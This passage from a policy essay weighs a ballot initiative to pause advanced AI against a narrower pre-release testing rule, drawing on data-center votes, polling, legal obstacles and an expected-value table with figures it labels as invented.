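None of these measures asked voters whether companies should build more powerful AI. Reporters mostly found local concerns. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions electricity costs, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasizes utility bills and pollution. In *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026), public policy professor Shobita Parthasarathy also described anger at the power of technology companies. That anger might lead voters to support an AI pause, but worry about water or noise probably wouldn't.

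Voters also had little to lose, because a town that bans data centers can still use AI that runs elsewhere, whereas a real pause in AI development would delay new products for everyone. A ban also keeps the town as it is, which gave cautious voters who would normally vote against changing the law a reason to support it.

The places that voted weren't typical either, since residents usually organized where a developer had proposed a project nearby or where they had seen the same happen in a neighboring town. But opposition extends beyond those places. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* (2026) cites a Wisconsin poll in which 69 percent of voters, including 62 percent of Republicans, thought the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits.

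The votes are therefore good evidence that people will restrict part of the AI industry when they see local harm. To find out whether they would restrict AI itself, a city could hold a non-binding vote on an AI pause, much as towns in Illinois did on data centers. The vote would be cheap, though the first one would probably be in a city whose residents already liked the idea.

### The cost of a statewide pause measure

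California is the obvious state for a pause initiative, since several leading AI companies are based there. The next regular statewide election for initiatives is in November 2028, which may be too late for a group that expects advanced AI sooner. Sponsors would also have to settle the text about a year in advance, so a definition of "advanced AI" written in 2027 might seem outdated by the vote.

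After paying about $8 million for signatures, the sponsors would need money to campaign, and their opponents could easily outspend them. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and similar companies spent about $200 million to pass Proposition 22, which let them keep treating drivers as contractors. A pause would threaten AI companies with far greater losses, although they might not spend that much on a measure certain to fail.

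The industry already has campaign groups, including Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money to candidates). Its donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Ruddock writes that its network spent millions on the 2026 elections and achieved little. However, those were mostly races between candidates. In an initiative campaign, the industry would only need voters to doubt the initiative's text, and it could offer a milder measure, as OpenAI did with its chatbot initiative.

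Some supporters of AI regulation might oppose a pause. Liz Shuler, who leads the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, has said that "data centers will be built." Unions whose members build them may not want construction to stop.

Polls suggest that a narrower measure would start with an advantage. In October 2026, over 70 percent of voters in Iowa and Ohio supported AI safety measures, according to Stanciuc's *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (2026). There is less polling on a pause. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, 64 percent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed.

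Support of 64 percent in the survey does not make a pause likely to pass, because popular proposals often lose 20 points or more between the polls and the vote. The survey question also mentioned safety but not lost jobs, Chinese competition or the cost of enforcement, all of which opponents would raise in their ads. A well-funded campaign might still get over 40 percent, which would be a respectable defeat, but a sweeping or carelessly worded measure could do much worse.

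### What a state could enforce

A state could forbid companies to train large models within its borders. To keep them from moving the work elsewhere, it could also try to ban the sale of models trained in violation of its rules. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld Proposition 12, a California initiative that bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even those raised in other states. A similar AI rule in California would give companies a reason to comply wherever they trained their models, because few would want to lose the state's customers.

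Enforcing the measure would be harder than inspecting a pig farm, because state officials would need to know how much computation a company had used in another state or country. They could demand records and fine companies that lied, but they couldn't stop a company from keeping a powerful model for its own research. They also couldn't stop a company that gave up the California market.

Congress could also cancel a state pause by passing a weaker national rule, because under the Constitution a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. This is called preemption. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to start legal challenges to state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome. The order can't cancel a state law by itself, but a long court case could delay one. Klaus and colleagues note that the order suggested leaving child safety to the states,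 so the chatbot initiatives faced less of this risk than a pause would.

Companies could also argue that a pause violated their First Amendment right to free speech. A federal judge blocked a California law on AI-generated election content on free speech grounds in 2025. The argument seems weaker against limits on training than against limits on what people publish, but courts have hardly considered it.

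States have the clearest power over construction. According to Stanciuc, Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45 percent of planned US capacity. If those states acted together, they might slow AI development in a way that one state's ban on training couldn't. But companies could move some projects to other states or abroad, and governors worried about electricity prices may let construction resume once developers agree to pay for their own power.

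### Comparing a pause, a narrower measure and neither

Suppose a group must choose whether to run a sweeping initiative to pause advanced AI, run a narrower one that requires independent testing before companies release their largest models, or run neither and spend the money on its other work. The invented figures below show how much each effect is worth to the group, in millions of dollars.

| | Pause | Testing rule | Neither |
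|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing | 2% | 50% | |
| Value if it passes, allowing for legal trouble | 300 | 100 | |
| Expected value of passing | 6 | 50 | 0 |
| Better chance of a testing law after a defeat | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Publicity | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lost credibility | −5 | −4 | 0 |
| Money spent | −15 | −30 | 0 |
| **Total** | **−2** | **22** | **0** |

The fourth row is based on the assumption that the defeat of either measure makes a later testing law 10 percentage points more likely. The pause nearly always loses, so its expected gain is almost 10 points, while the testing rule loses only half the time, so its expected gain is 5. A defeat for the testing rule damages credibility more, because politicians had expected the rule to do well, but that defeat also happens only half the time. The testing campaign spends more because it has a real chance of winning and its opponents fight harder.

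On these numbers, the testing rule is clearly best and the pause is slightly worse than doing nothing, but this ranking depends on the assumptions.

| Change in one assumption | Pause | Testing rule | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defeated pause makes a testing law 40 points more likely | **27** | 22 | 0 |
| A defeated pause makes a testing law 10 points less likely | −22 | **22** | 0 |
| A defeated pause costs no credibility | 3 | **22** | 0 |
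| The donors would give the money to nothing else useful | 13 | **52** | 0 |
| Opponents cut the testing rule's chance of passing to 20% | −2 | −7 | **0** |
| Legislators will probably pass a testing law anyway, so winning one is worth only 40 | −8 | −11 | **0** |

*The best option in each row is in bold.*

The pause would be a better choice than the testing rule only if its defeat made a testing law about 35 percentage points more likely. That seems too much to expect, since only 30 percent of defeated Swiss initiatives won any concession.

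The pause measure would need to raise the chance of a testing law by only about 12 percentage points to be better than doing nothing. Nobody has good enough evidence to rule that out, so the decision would depend on how much the defeat hurt the group's reputation and what else the group could do with $15 million. If the campaign cost $50 million instead, the required increase would be nearly 50 percentage points.

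The last two rows of the second table are the most relevant to California. The state's legislature has already passed laws on transparency and independent audits, so an initiative repeating them would add little. A narrow initiative makes more sense where legislators are blocking a popular rule, or where a governor has vetoed it, as Newsom did with the chatbot bill. Even then, the sponsors might do best to withdraw the initiative in return for a good law.

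### Publicity when voters are already paying attention

Publicity has a low value in the comparison because AI is already in the news. Stanciuc cites a November exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

Suppose a campaign gets one in three people who don't care about an issue to start caring. If only 10 percent care beforehand, the campaign adds 30 percentage points. If 56 percent already care, it adds about 15 for the same money. The gain in the second case would probably be even smaller, because the people who still don't care have already ignored a lot of coverage.

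But the exit poll asked about AI and data centers together. Someone who voted because of an electricity bill may never have thought about losing control of advanced AI. Publicity would be more useful if it drew attention to that danger. Sponsors could run a mock campaign to test whether it does before spending millions on signatures.
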